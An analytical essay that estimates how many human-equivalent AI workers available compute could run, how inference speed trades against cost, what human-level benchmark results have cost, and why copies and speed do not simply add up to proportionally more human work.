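This estimate assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth the same as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, Epoch also used results from METR, a research organisation that times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of work would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would do as much as 2.4 million to 24 million people working eight hours each.

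Combining the two approaches gives a median estimate of 7 million copies, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Other researchers divide the available computation by an estimate of what a human brain performs, instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would be enough to run about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million workers is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would require an estimate of about 50 million.

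Even a factor of 70 overstates the gap, because the 7 million are people who work eight hours a day, whereas the 100,000 brains run for all 24. Running all day, the brains would match about 300,000 such workers, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 23. The remaining gap reflects how little computation GPT-5 uses per token. A copy that generated tokens at Epoch's human thinking speed would need roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than the brain estimate.

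### What counts as one person

Most of the disagreement between estimates comes from how they convert tokens into people. Spread over 24 hours, 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. The table divides that rate by the baselines different forecasters use, converted to tokens per second.

| What counts as one person | Tokens per second | People matched at any moment |
|---|---|---|
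| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens a minute | 1.7 | 130 million |
| Epoch AI: thinking at 380 words a minute | 8.4 | 26 million |
| Davidson: 10 tokens a second | 10 | 22 million |
| AI 2027: 10 words a second | 13.3 | 17 million |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 28 to 280 | 0.8 to 8 million |

The 26 million in the second row is Epoch's 80 million workers, converted from eight-hour shifts to the number working at any one moment. AI 2027's 10 words are a third more text than Davidson's 10 tokens, because a token is shorter than a word.

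The first four rows all assume that the machine needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work. The last row does not, and it is the only one based on finished work, so it is the best guide for programming. It gives little information about other jobs. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than one would expect from a person's thinking time, so the last row would undercount the workforce for translation.

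The choice of conversion also changes the estimate for a single company. Epoch AI calculated from Meta's reported token use that each Meta employee uses about 1 million output tokens a day on average. At human thinking speed, that is equivalent to four digital workers per employee, but based on GPT-5's record on METR's tasks, it is equivalent to between 0.125 and 1.25.

Prices offer another way to convert computing power into a number of workers. Milkweed's *Compute as People* used METR's tasks and found that about $80 of AI use replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 for each hour. Amazon charged about twice that to rent an H100 for an hour, so half an hour of chip time equalled an hour of expert work. On this basis, the world's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 could match 8 million people, or just under 1% of the world's knowledge workers. But this estimate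 depends as much on the rental price as on the AI's performance. Erdil assumes $2 an hour for the same chip. At that price, $6 buys three hours of chip time, and the same hardware matches only 1.3 million people.

### Five ways to guess a future number

For a system that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster has no token counts to start from and must guess how much computation each copy will need. Take a hypothetical model trained in 2030 with 2 × 10^29 operations over 100 days. Its training hardware performs about 2.3 × 10^22 operations a second. Counting a person as 10 tokens a second, five methods give these results:

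| Method | Copies |
|---|---|
| Keep the ratio between training compute and compute per token that GPT-3 or GPT-4 had | 10,000 to 700,000 |
| Assume a token costs no more to generate than in 2024 | 8.6 billion |
| Give each copy the computation of one brain, at 10^15 operations a second | 23 million |
| Take 100 million H100-equivalents, and a model 100 times the size of GPT-4 | 26 million |
| As in the row above, but the model needs 1,000 tokens for each one a person needs | 26,000 |

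The first method is the hardest to defend because its fixed ratio makes the compute per token rise as fast as the compute for training, so a larger training run never yields more copies. The second method, Aschenbrenner's, assumes that the compute per token stays constant. It starts from a guess that OpenAI was generating about 9 million tokens a second in 2024 and multiplies that by the growth in training compute, about 9,500-fold.

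The third and fourth methods give very similar results, but this is a coincidence, because one relies on neuroscience and the other on memory speeds. In the fourth method, an H100 generates 256 tokens a second with GPT-4 but only 2.6 with a model 100 times larger. Davidson's rule for how model size grows with training would also give about 28 million copies, but this is not independent confirmation because the fourth method uses the same rule.

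The last method adjusts for quality by a factor of 1,000, but a forecaster could choose many other factors. GPT-5's use of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour corresponds to a factor between about 3 and 28 on this baseline. The first human-level system could need a much larger factor if it reached that level mainly by reasoning for a long time, as Ord describes.

### Why faster copies use more hardware

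None of these totals fixes how fast each copy runs, because sharing one reading of the model's weights among more copies makes tokens cheaper but each copy slower. Epoch AI worked out by how much for Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input, the time in milliseconds to give 1,000 tokens of output to each of B copies is roughly the larger of

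869 + 0.5B and 1.5B

Reading the weights takes 869 milliseconds, however many copies share them. The 0.5B term is the time spent reading the copies' stored contexts, and the 1.5B term is the time spent on arithmetic.

| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,140 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 670,000 |
| 8,700 | 77 | 670,000 |

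Up to about 870 copies, each added copy increases total output a lot and slows the others only a little. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so total output stops rising and each added copy slows the rest. Running ten copies instead of 870 makes each copy about one and a half times as fast and each token nearly 60 times as expensive.

These speeds are idealised, since the formula ignores the time chips spend communicating. After fitting its model to 111 real test runs, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the rack's maximum output to about 400,000 tokens a second. Customers also get far lower speeds. In May 2026 Epoch found GPT-5.5 running at about 30 to 35 tokens a second, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. These models write three to six times as fast as a person producing 10 tokens a second, which is below the 10 to 100 times in Amodei's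 description. If human speed is instead estimated from the number of tokens GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, the models work at between a tenth of human speed and twice human speed.

Running a model faster becomes very expensive near its maximum speed. For a model with GPT-4's reported design, Erdil calculates that 100 H100s can serve 213 requests at once at 61 tokens a second each. At $2 an hour for each chip, that is about 94 cents an hour per request. Reaching the maximum of 106 tokens a second takes 460 chips for a single request, at $920 an hour. The 74% increase in speed therefore multiplies the cost per copy by almost 1,000. An operator would stop well short of the maximum, but the limit shows why nobody can turn a million ordinary copies into 10,000 copies that each run 100 times faster.

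By Erdil's rule of thumb, speed also falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model 100 times larger runs about ten times slower. Speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, so eight times the bandwidth doubles the speed. With each of the last few generations of Nvidia chips, speed at a given cost per token rose by about 25%, while the number of chips needed to serve a model halved. If that continues, better hardware will increase the number of copies much faster than their speed.

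### AI 2027's copies and speeds

AI 2027 is unusual in forecasting number and speed together. Its compute supplement, from April 2025, describes hypothetical chips designed for running models, each about 60 times the area of an H100. A compressed model of 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes of a chip's memory, which leaves about 11 terabytes for the stored context of 440 copies. To produce one token for every copy, the chip must read all 16 terabytes, which it can do 45 times a second at 720 terabytes a second. In this arrangement, 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.

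For the arrangement with only 1,000 copies, the forecast spreads the model over groups of ten chips, with each group serving ten copies, and assumes that the chips lose no time exchanging results. Erdil identifies the delay from these exchanges as the main limit on speed with existing hardware, so the forecast's top speed is probably too high.

The forecast guesses that a leading company would settle between the two, using about 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers.

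| 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Speed relative to a person at 10 words a second | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 17 times | 5 million |
| Second quarter | 400,000 | 290 | 22 times | 9 million |
| Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 27 times | 14 million |
| Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 32 times | 19 million |

The summary of the same forecast gives a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, or 50 million human-equivalents. That is more than twice the figure in the last row, perhaps because the rows are quarterly averages.

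AI 2027 expects the systems of early 2027 to be superhuman coders, which by its definition must finish tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. A job that takes the engineer an hour must therefore take the coder two minutes. At the forecast's 230 tokens a second, it can write at most about 27,600 tokens in that time, and fewer if it has to wait for programs to run. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour's work. The coder can therefore meet the definition only if it uses between a thirty-sixth and a quarter as many tokens as GPT-5, or splits each task among several copies. A better model might well do that, but we can't tell from its token speed alone.

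The hardware part of the forecast has been roughly accurate so far. The forecast for 2025 was the equivalent of 18 million H100s worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million had been sold by the end of that year, of which 12 to 16 million were probably installed and working.

### The estimate with 2026 data

Epoch AI has since published a better estimate of the chips in its original 2025 calculation. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to running models for users, which makes roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, 1.8 times the 480,000 in the original calculation. If everything else stays the same, the number of digital workers rises in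 proportion.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents running models | Digital workers on eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original estimate | 480,000 | 7 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million |
| Five leading developers, if each uses half its chips this way | 3.1 million | 45 million |
| Every installed AI chip in the world (16 million) | 16 million | 230 million |

The five developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI has a figure for the split between research and use at only one of them, OpenAI, so the third row is a guess about the other four. The 230 million workers in the last row correspond to about 78 million running at any one moment, a quarter of the number Karnofsky imagined a single developer running.

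Uncertainty about the chips puts OpenAI's estimated 13 million workers between about 9 and 16 million. Uncertainty about the human baseline is much larger, spanning a factor of hundreds, and newer chip data cannot reduce it. The table also still uses GPT-5, although OpenAI has released newer models. GPT-5.5 costs about three times as much per token. If that is because each token takes three times the computation, OpenAI's chips could run only about 4 million workers, unless GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens for the same job.

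Long tasks reduce the number further. As an agent works, it accumulates text that the chip must read again for every new token, and coding sessions easily reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. The total falls to 6 billion at 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of AI coding, and to 500 million at 128,000. If one person's work equals 10 tokens a second, the chips could match 2 billion people at 8,000 tokens of input but only 50 million at 128,000.

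Customers already use much of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that demand could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and thinks it is growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' total output grows about 3.4-fold. The figure of 13 million digital workers for OpenAI counts the computing that now answers ChatGPT's users, so to use them all as researchers, OpenAI would have to stop serving many of those users or buy more chips.

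## What human-level results cost

The number of digital workers that OpenAI's chips can run and the price of each job both depend on how many tokens a model needs to finish the job. In 2025 Ord predicted that the first systems to match people might need so much inference that they would cost far more than people do. Several organisations have since published scores and prices together, so readers can check the prediction for particular tasks. Each test covers a few skills at most, so none gives the price of a system that can do roughly everything a person can.

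### The same puzzles a year later

ARC-AGI-1 is a test of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver works out a rule from a few examples of one grid turning into another, then applies it to a new grid. Two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition based on the test.

In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, try an unreleased preview of o3 on 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The foundation had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

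Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra 12 points came from making more attempts rather than reasoning longer on each one. The higher setting made 171 times as many attempts but took only about ten times as long (13.8 minutes per puzzle, compared with 1.3), presumably because many attempts ran at once.

The cost of the o3 preview's result is less certain than its score, because OpenAI was not selling the preview and ARC Prize had to use the price of another model. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677 at the lower setting, or $17 each, and that the higher setting used 172 times the compute, which implies about $2,900 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally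 estimated* put the new figure for the higher setting at possibly $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the $80 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o3-pro, and its page now lists $26 per puzzle at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher. One entry seems not to have been updated, since it still shows $167 for each public puzzle at the lower setting, where $80 per million tokens would give $22.

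On the current figures, the preview at its lower setting cost five times as much as a person, and at its higher setting about 900 times as much. The higher setting cost $453,000 more for the 100 puzzles and solved about 12 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle solved.

OpenAI never sold this system and confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. Later models passed the preview's scores at much lower prices.

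| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* also compares GPT-5.2 Pro's cost with the preview's, which was roughly $4,500. The last row shows a score in the human testers' range, achieved for about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people.

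How fast the price fell depends on the starting point. From the preview's higher setting to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost per puzzle fell nearly 9,000-fold in little more than a year. From the lower setting to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about the same, it fell 53-fold in eleven months. Most of the difference arises because the higher setting wastefully made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three quarters of the test's public training puzzles, and later developers may have prepared for the test as well, so the price may have fallen less for similar puzzles that nobody had trained for.

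### Open mathematics problems on a fixed budget

In September 2026 Epoch AI tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures, nearly all from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, picked conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

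GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two of the 68. One cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. Four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none.

A pricing problem in this run showed that its score depends on the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software calculated the cost of each attempt using an older model's price, which was about half the real one. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and removed a third solution, which had cost $405.

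| Limit per conjecture | Conjectures solved in the benchmark run |
|---|---|
| $200 | 0 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $500 | 3 |

These rows are approximate, because the model could see a running total of its spending and paced itself accordingly. It might have worked differently under a real limit of $200, and in a later attempt GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two conjectures for $47.

That attempt was one of many that Epoch AI made outside the benchmark, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. The most expensive solution cost $1,384 and took 84 hours, which would have exceeded both of the benchmark's limits. The average cost per solved conjecture was about $44,000, against about $10,000 in the benchmark run, though the $220,000 also covered solving some conjectures several times.

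The extra attempts also bear on the earlier calculation of how repeated tries raise the chance of success. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in ten out of ten attempts, but solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, as the benchmark score might suggest, 172 attempts would have produced about five solutions, and the chance of none would have been about 0.6%. The 3% score therefore mostly reflects which conjectures the model can solve. Repetition helped in only a few cases. The model solved two conjectures in one attempt out of three, and another in two out of four.

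These results have no human price because no person had produced them. As a rough comparison, $10,000 buys 33 hours at the $300 an hour that Greenblatt assumed for a top expert, and a mathematician would probably need far longer to write a paper of this quality. Part of the AI's cost also comes from making the proof checkable. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Checking proofs then costs little, but mathematicians still need time to work out what they mean.

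*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The 17 include solutions found without a set budget, so the total shows that more of the conjectures could be solved, but not what it costs to solve one.

### Why studies of the price disagree

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a whole test. This accounts for the fact that newer models tend to use more tokens per question. For the best-value models on sale, the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For the highest-scoring model available at each date, the price of running the test rose by a factor of 3 to 18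 a year.

The price of inference can fall while the cost of the best score rises. If a fixed amount of inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before. About half the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on the mathematics test and on a test of fixing software bugs.

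The result for fixing bugs is the least certain. It rests on 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall in price to an annual rise of about 47%. The shortage of data matters because companies have used AI agents most heavily in software.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported a faster fall in the price of AI, 13-fold a year. The figure tracks the lowest cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance since 2023, across models and reasoning settings.

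*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 4,605 test scores to estimate how list prices vary with a model's capability, and tracks the price of a fixed level of capability over time. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product from month to month, which misses most of the change in this market because better models are released at about the price of the ones they replace.

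| Study | What it follows | Change in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to complete a task at a fixed level | Falls about 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a test at a fixed score, best-value models | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a test with the top-scoring model | Rises 3- to 18-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, all models | Falls about 40% |
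| Zhu | List price per token of the same model | Falls about 7% |

The estimated 40% decline is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10% to about 59%. The decline came in steps when new models entered the market, and Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026. The estimate also depends heavily on which tests define capability. When Zhu removed six tests that showed signs of having leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the price fell much more slowly under two of the three statistical treatments.

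Zhu reported in the first version of the study, from August 2026, that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used extra tokens faster than tokens got cheaper. Zhu withdrew this claim in the November revision. The token counts came from only one moment, July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied them to every earlier month, so the data could not show how token use had changed. The counts also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, too few to test that figure.

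American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March, according to figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported by Fortune (2026). Part of this drop may come from customers switching to weaker models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% to 45% in roughly a month. A company that switches pays less per token even if no model's price changes.

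The studies of whole tasks are the relevant ones for estimating when a system becomes cheaper than a person. A system that costs ten times as much as a person would match the human price after about 11 months at Epoch AI's rate, and after 12 to 17 months at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found. The price fell much faster than that on ARC-AGI-1, where the higher setting went from 900 times the human price to a tenth of it in little more than a year. Gundlach and colleagues did find that prices fell faster at higher scores, by about 31-fold a year in their top group on the science test and only 1.7-fold in the bottom one.

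### What an hour of agent work costs

Ord's essay on the cost of AI agents compared the price of running a model with the time a person would need for the same task. The hourly price rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. xAI's Grok 4 ranged from 40 cents an hour at its most economical to $13 an hour at the point where extra spending began to bring little improvement. o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a person charges, on the longest tasks it could complete, which take a person an hour and a half.

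These prices are for an agent that fails half the time. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and costs nothing to detect, each successful hour costs twice as much, or $700 for o3 at its limit.

Redwood Research objected that a longer task should cost more, as it would for a person. That explains only a small part of the increase in GPT-5's cost, which rises 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, as the task gets 2.7 times as long. In a footnote to its post, Redwood guesses that for easily checked work, doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight times as much inference. At that rate, a task 2.7 times as long would cost about 19 times as much, which is not far from the increase for GPT-5 near its limit.

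Ord's high prices apply at the top of each model's range. A different calculation puts the cost of a task at the 50% time horizon of recent frontier models at roughly 3% of the human cost, with no increase as the models improved. The two results may differ mainly in how they choose the budget. Ord's prices include all the spending needed to get everything a model can do, and the price is lower if spending stops once more of it doesn't help much.

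Epoch AI partly agrees with Ord. When a model can already solve a task with more inference, using more inference often seems cheaper than training the model further. Further training makes new tasks possible, largely because the model learns to make good use of longer outputs, and harder tasks often need more steps. If that is right, the price at the top of the range will stay high for each new model, but the tasks in that range will change.

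### The claim of work done 100 times more cheaply

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to set tasks from their own work, then had other professionals compare the models' results with the experts' without knowing which was which. OpenAI said the best models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts, but that these figures covered only the model's running time and price, not the human oversight, revision and integration that a workplace would need.

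The paper's figures cover the cost of checking results as well as producing them. An expert spent 404 minutes on a task on average, time worth $361, and a reviewer needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to judge a result. GPT-5 cost less than $1 per task, and its work was at least as good as the expert's about 39% of the time.

| How the task gets done | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | $361 | 404 minutes |
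| GPT-5 once, reviewer checks, expert redoes what fails | $307 | 360 minutes |
| GPT-5 again and again until the reviewer accepts | $223 | 291 minutes |
| GPT-5 with no review | Under $1 | A few minutes |

With review, the saving is 15% to 38% of the cost, and a buyer who skips review gets work that is worse than an expert's about six times in ten. The third row also assumes that each new try has the same 39% chance of success, which the Erdős results make doubtful.

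Once running the model costs almost nothing, further price cuts barely change the first three rows, and cheaper review would help more. Using AI saves money only if the model succeeds more than about 24% of the time, because that is the ratio of the review cost to the expert's cost. If every result is reviewed for $86, even a model that always succeeded would be only about four times cheaper than the expert.

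GDPval also gives the model a complete brief. In most jobs somebody has to find out what the client wants, which documents matter and who must approve the result, and neither column includes the time this takes.

Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention, although OpenAI had just announced an "automated research intern". If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour on such an intervention, that adds $50 to the task on top of the token cost.

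### How long the expensive period lasted

ARC-AGI-1 had an expensive early period. A score of about 75% cost more than a person in December 2024, but much less than a person by November 2025 at the latest. For a score near 90%, this period lasted until early 2026, just over a year after the o3 preview. The evidence for software is thinner, but at the top of its range o3 cost more per hour than a person, and GPT-5, released four months later, did longer tasks at about a third of that hourly price.

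GDPval's tasks do not fit this pattern because running the model was never the expensive part. The Erdős conjectures do not fit it either. Their cost is high for a single answer, but probably low compared with paying a mathematician to get the same result.

The prediction held for some tasks, and for those it lasted about a year. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, AI capabilities become cheap after a delay, while the newest stay expensive. That helps explain why bills rise while prices fall. IMD reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers started using a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month.

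A system that could replace a whole worker would have to do the expensive tasks too, so it could stay expensive for longer than any single test did. Suppose the accounting model does nine tenths of the job at $1 an hour and the last tenth, the unusual cases, at o3's $350 an hour. The average is about $36 an hour, nearly all of it from the unusual cases. A firm could keep the model cheap by giving those cases to a person, but the model would then no longer do the whole job.

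## Whether copies and speed add up to more human work

If human-level work becomes cheap, a company might run a million copies of a model at ten times human speed. Under the identity W = copies × speed, they would count as ten million people. Published estimates of how many copies existing computers could run use the same conversion.

Converting copies and speed into an amount of human work is right for separate jobs that a copy can finish without waiting for anybody. Preparing accounts for a million unrelated small firms comes close to this. The conversion is wrong when part of a job can't be hurried, when copies repeat one another's work, or when they all make the same mistake. A simple formula describes each of these cases.

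### Work that cannot be hurried

Suppose a set of accounts takes a person ten hours: nine at the desk, and one waiting for the client to answer questions. A copy that works 30 times faster finishes the desk work in 18 minutes, but the client still takes an hour. The whole job takes 1.3 hours, about 7.7 times faster than before. If f is the share of the job that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes, then

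overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that running many processors in parallel would speed computers up less than people hoped.

| Share of the job that speeds up | 10 times faster | 30 times faster | 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
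| 99% | 9.2 | 23 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up only the desk work in a job that is 90% desk work, the whole job can go at most ten times faster. The limit is the same whether 30 copies split the desk work or one copy does it 30 times faster, because clients still take as long to reply. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay from Second Thoughts, gives the examples of a crane operator, who can't work faster than the crane, and a support agent, who can't talk faster than the customer. In AI research, much of the delay comes from the time and hardware it takes to train a model.

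The law limits how soon one job is finished, but not how many jobs get done. A copy that is waiting for a client can start on another firm's accounts, so a company with enough clients can keep all its copies busy. This doesn't help if the remaining hour is an hour of human checking. A million copies at ten times human speed finish the desk work for about 1.1 million sets of accounts an hour, so about 1.1 million people must be checking at any moment to keep up. With fewer checkers, their number determines output, and faster copies only add to the accounts waiting to be checked.

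### Copies that repeat one another

A thousand copies that search for a better training algorithm will often try the same idea, because none of them knows in advance which ideas will fail. Economists who study research describe this with an exponent:

effective workers = N^λ

Here N is the number of workers and the exponent λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, workers don't duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, 1,000 copies do the work of about 32, and a million do the work of 1,000. At λ = 0.8, a million copies do the work of about 63,000. Aschenbrenner expected a million times more research effort to make progress only about ten times faster, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.17, although he blamed a shortage of chips for experiments more than duplication.

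The exponent for AI copies could be higher or lower than for people. Copies that start from the same weights and instructions may be more likely than human colleagues to have the same idea, but they can also share what they know more easily. Second Thoughts points out that a human team often depends on one person with rare knowledge, whereas a company could clone an AI that has such knowledge, along with its memories.

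Speed avoids this loss. One copy that runs 1,000 times faster than a person does 1,000 days of research in a day, and on each of those days it can use everything it learned on the earlier ones. If it keeps track of its notes, it has no reason to repeat itself. The exponent therefore applies to the number of copies but not to their speed. Amdahl's law applies to both, because neither more copies nor faster thinking shortens an experiment that takes a week.

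### Copies that make the same mistake

Suppose a company asks n copies to estimate a client's tax bill and averages their answers. If each error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average has variance σ²/n. If any two errors have correlation r, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent estimates that would be equally accurate is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 copies with r = 0.5, this is about two. A million copies would also count as about two, because the result can never exceed 1/r. The limit is ten at r = 0.1 and 100 at r = 0.01.

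This formula applies when somebody combines many judgements of the same question, as when copies review one another's work. It doesn't apply to copies doing different jobs. It also matters less when a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as a proof that software can check, because one success is then enough and how often repeated attempts differ matters more.

Making each copy faster does not add independent opinions. A copy that thinks for ten times as long may make fewer errors of its own, but it probably keeps the blind spots from its training. A different model, or information that the other copies lack, would help more.

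### Ten million people, recalculated

The same million copies at ten times human speed can amount to very different things:

| Kind of work | What the million copies amount to |
|---|---|
| Separate jobs, no waiting | 10 million people |
| Separate jobs, a tenth of each can't be hurried and copies sit idle meanwhile | 5.3 million people |
| One research problem, exponent 0.5 | 10,000 times one researcher |
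| One judgement, errors correlated at 0.5 | About two independent opinions |

People also duplicate one another's work, so at the exponent used in the research row, ten million people would achieve only about 3,200 times as much as one researcher. The copies could do about three times as much as those ten million people on a single problem, provided that nothing makes the copies wait. The phrase "ten million people" therefore understates what the copies could do, but readers would still be wrong to take it to mean ten million times one person's progress.

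A reader commenting on *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* suggested that an AI might be 10% better than experts at conceptual work that has to be done in sequence and 1,000% better at work that can be done in parallel. The reader said this was one reason some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI risk, expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research. They think capabilities research benefits more from running many experiments, while safety research benefits more from long, connected thought.

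Greenblatt replied that counting human-equivalents still gives a lower bound if a system is at least as good as top experts at everything, because each human-equivalent can replace an expert in any field. He is right about the supply of labour, but how much that labour speeds up a field depends on the exponent and on the share of the work that has to wait.

### Teams of agents on a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT tested whether teams of AI agents do better than one agent with the same computing budget. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, comparing a single agent with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, task and design. In one team design, the agents worked separately and a further step combined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinating agent,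 debated with one another, or did both.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Business workflows | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

Results on command-line tasks were mixed, and the average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%.

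The researchers examined the agents' steps to find out why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinating agent combined their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall in three steps. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The agents used their budget telling one another things that any of them could have looked up.

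Coordination also grew faster than team size. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which doubling the number of agents multiplies total reasoning steps by about 3.3. Extended to ten agents, the curve predicts 157 steps, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Because the budget was fixed, each agent in a larger team had less of it for reasoning, and the researchers put the practical limit at three or four agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, a weaker Google model did best with seven, while a stronger one did best with fewer in one of the team designs.

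The study also suggests that mixing models does not easily fix shared mistakes. In 13 combinations on the web research task, mixed teams under a coordinating agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams whose members debated one another gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger member.

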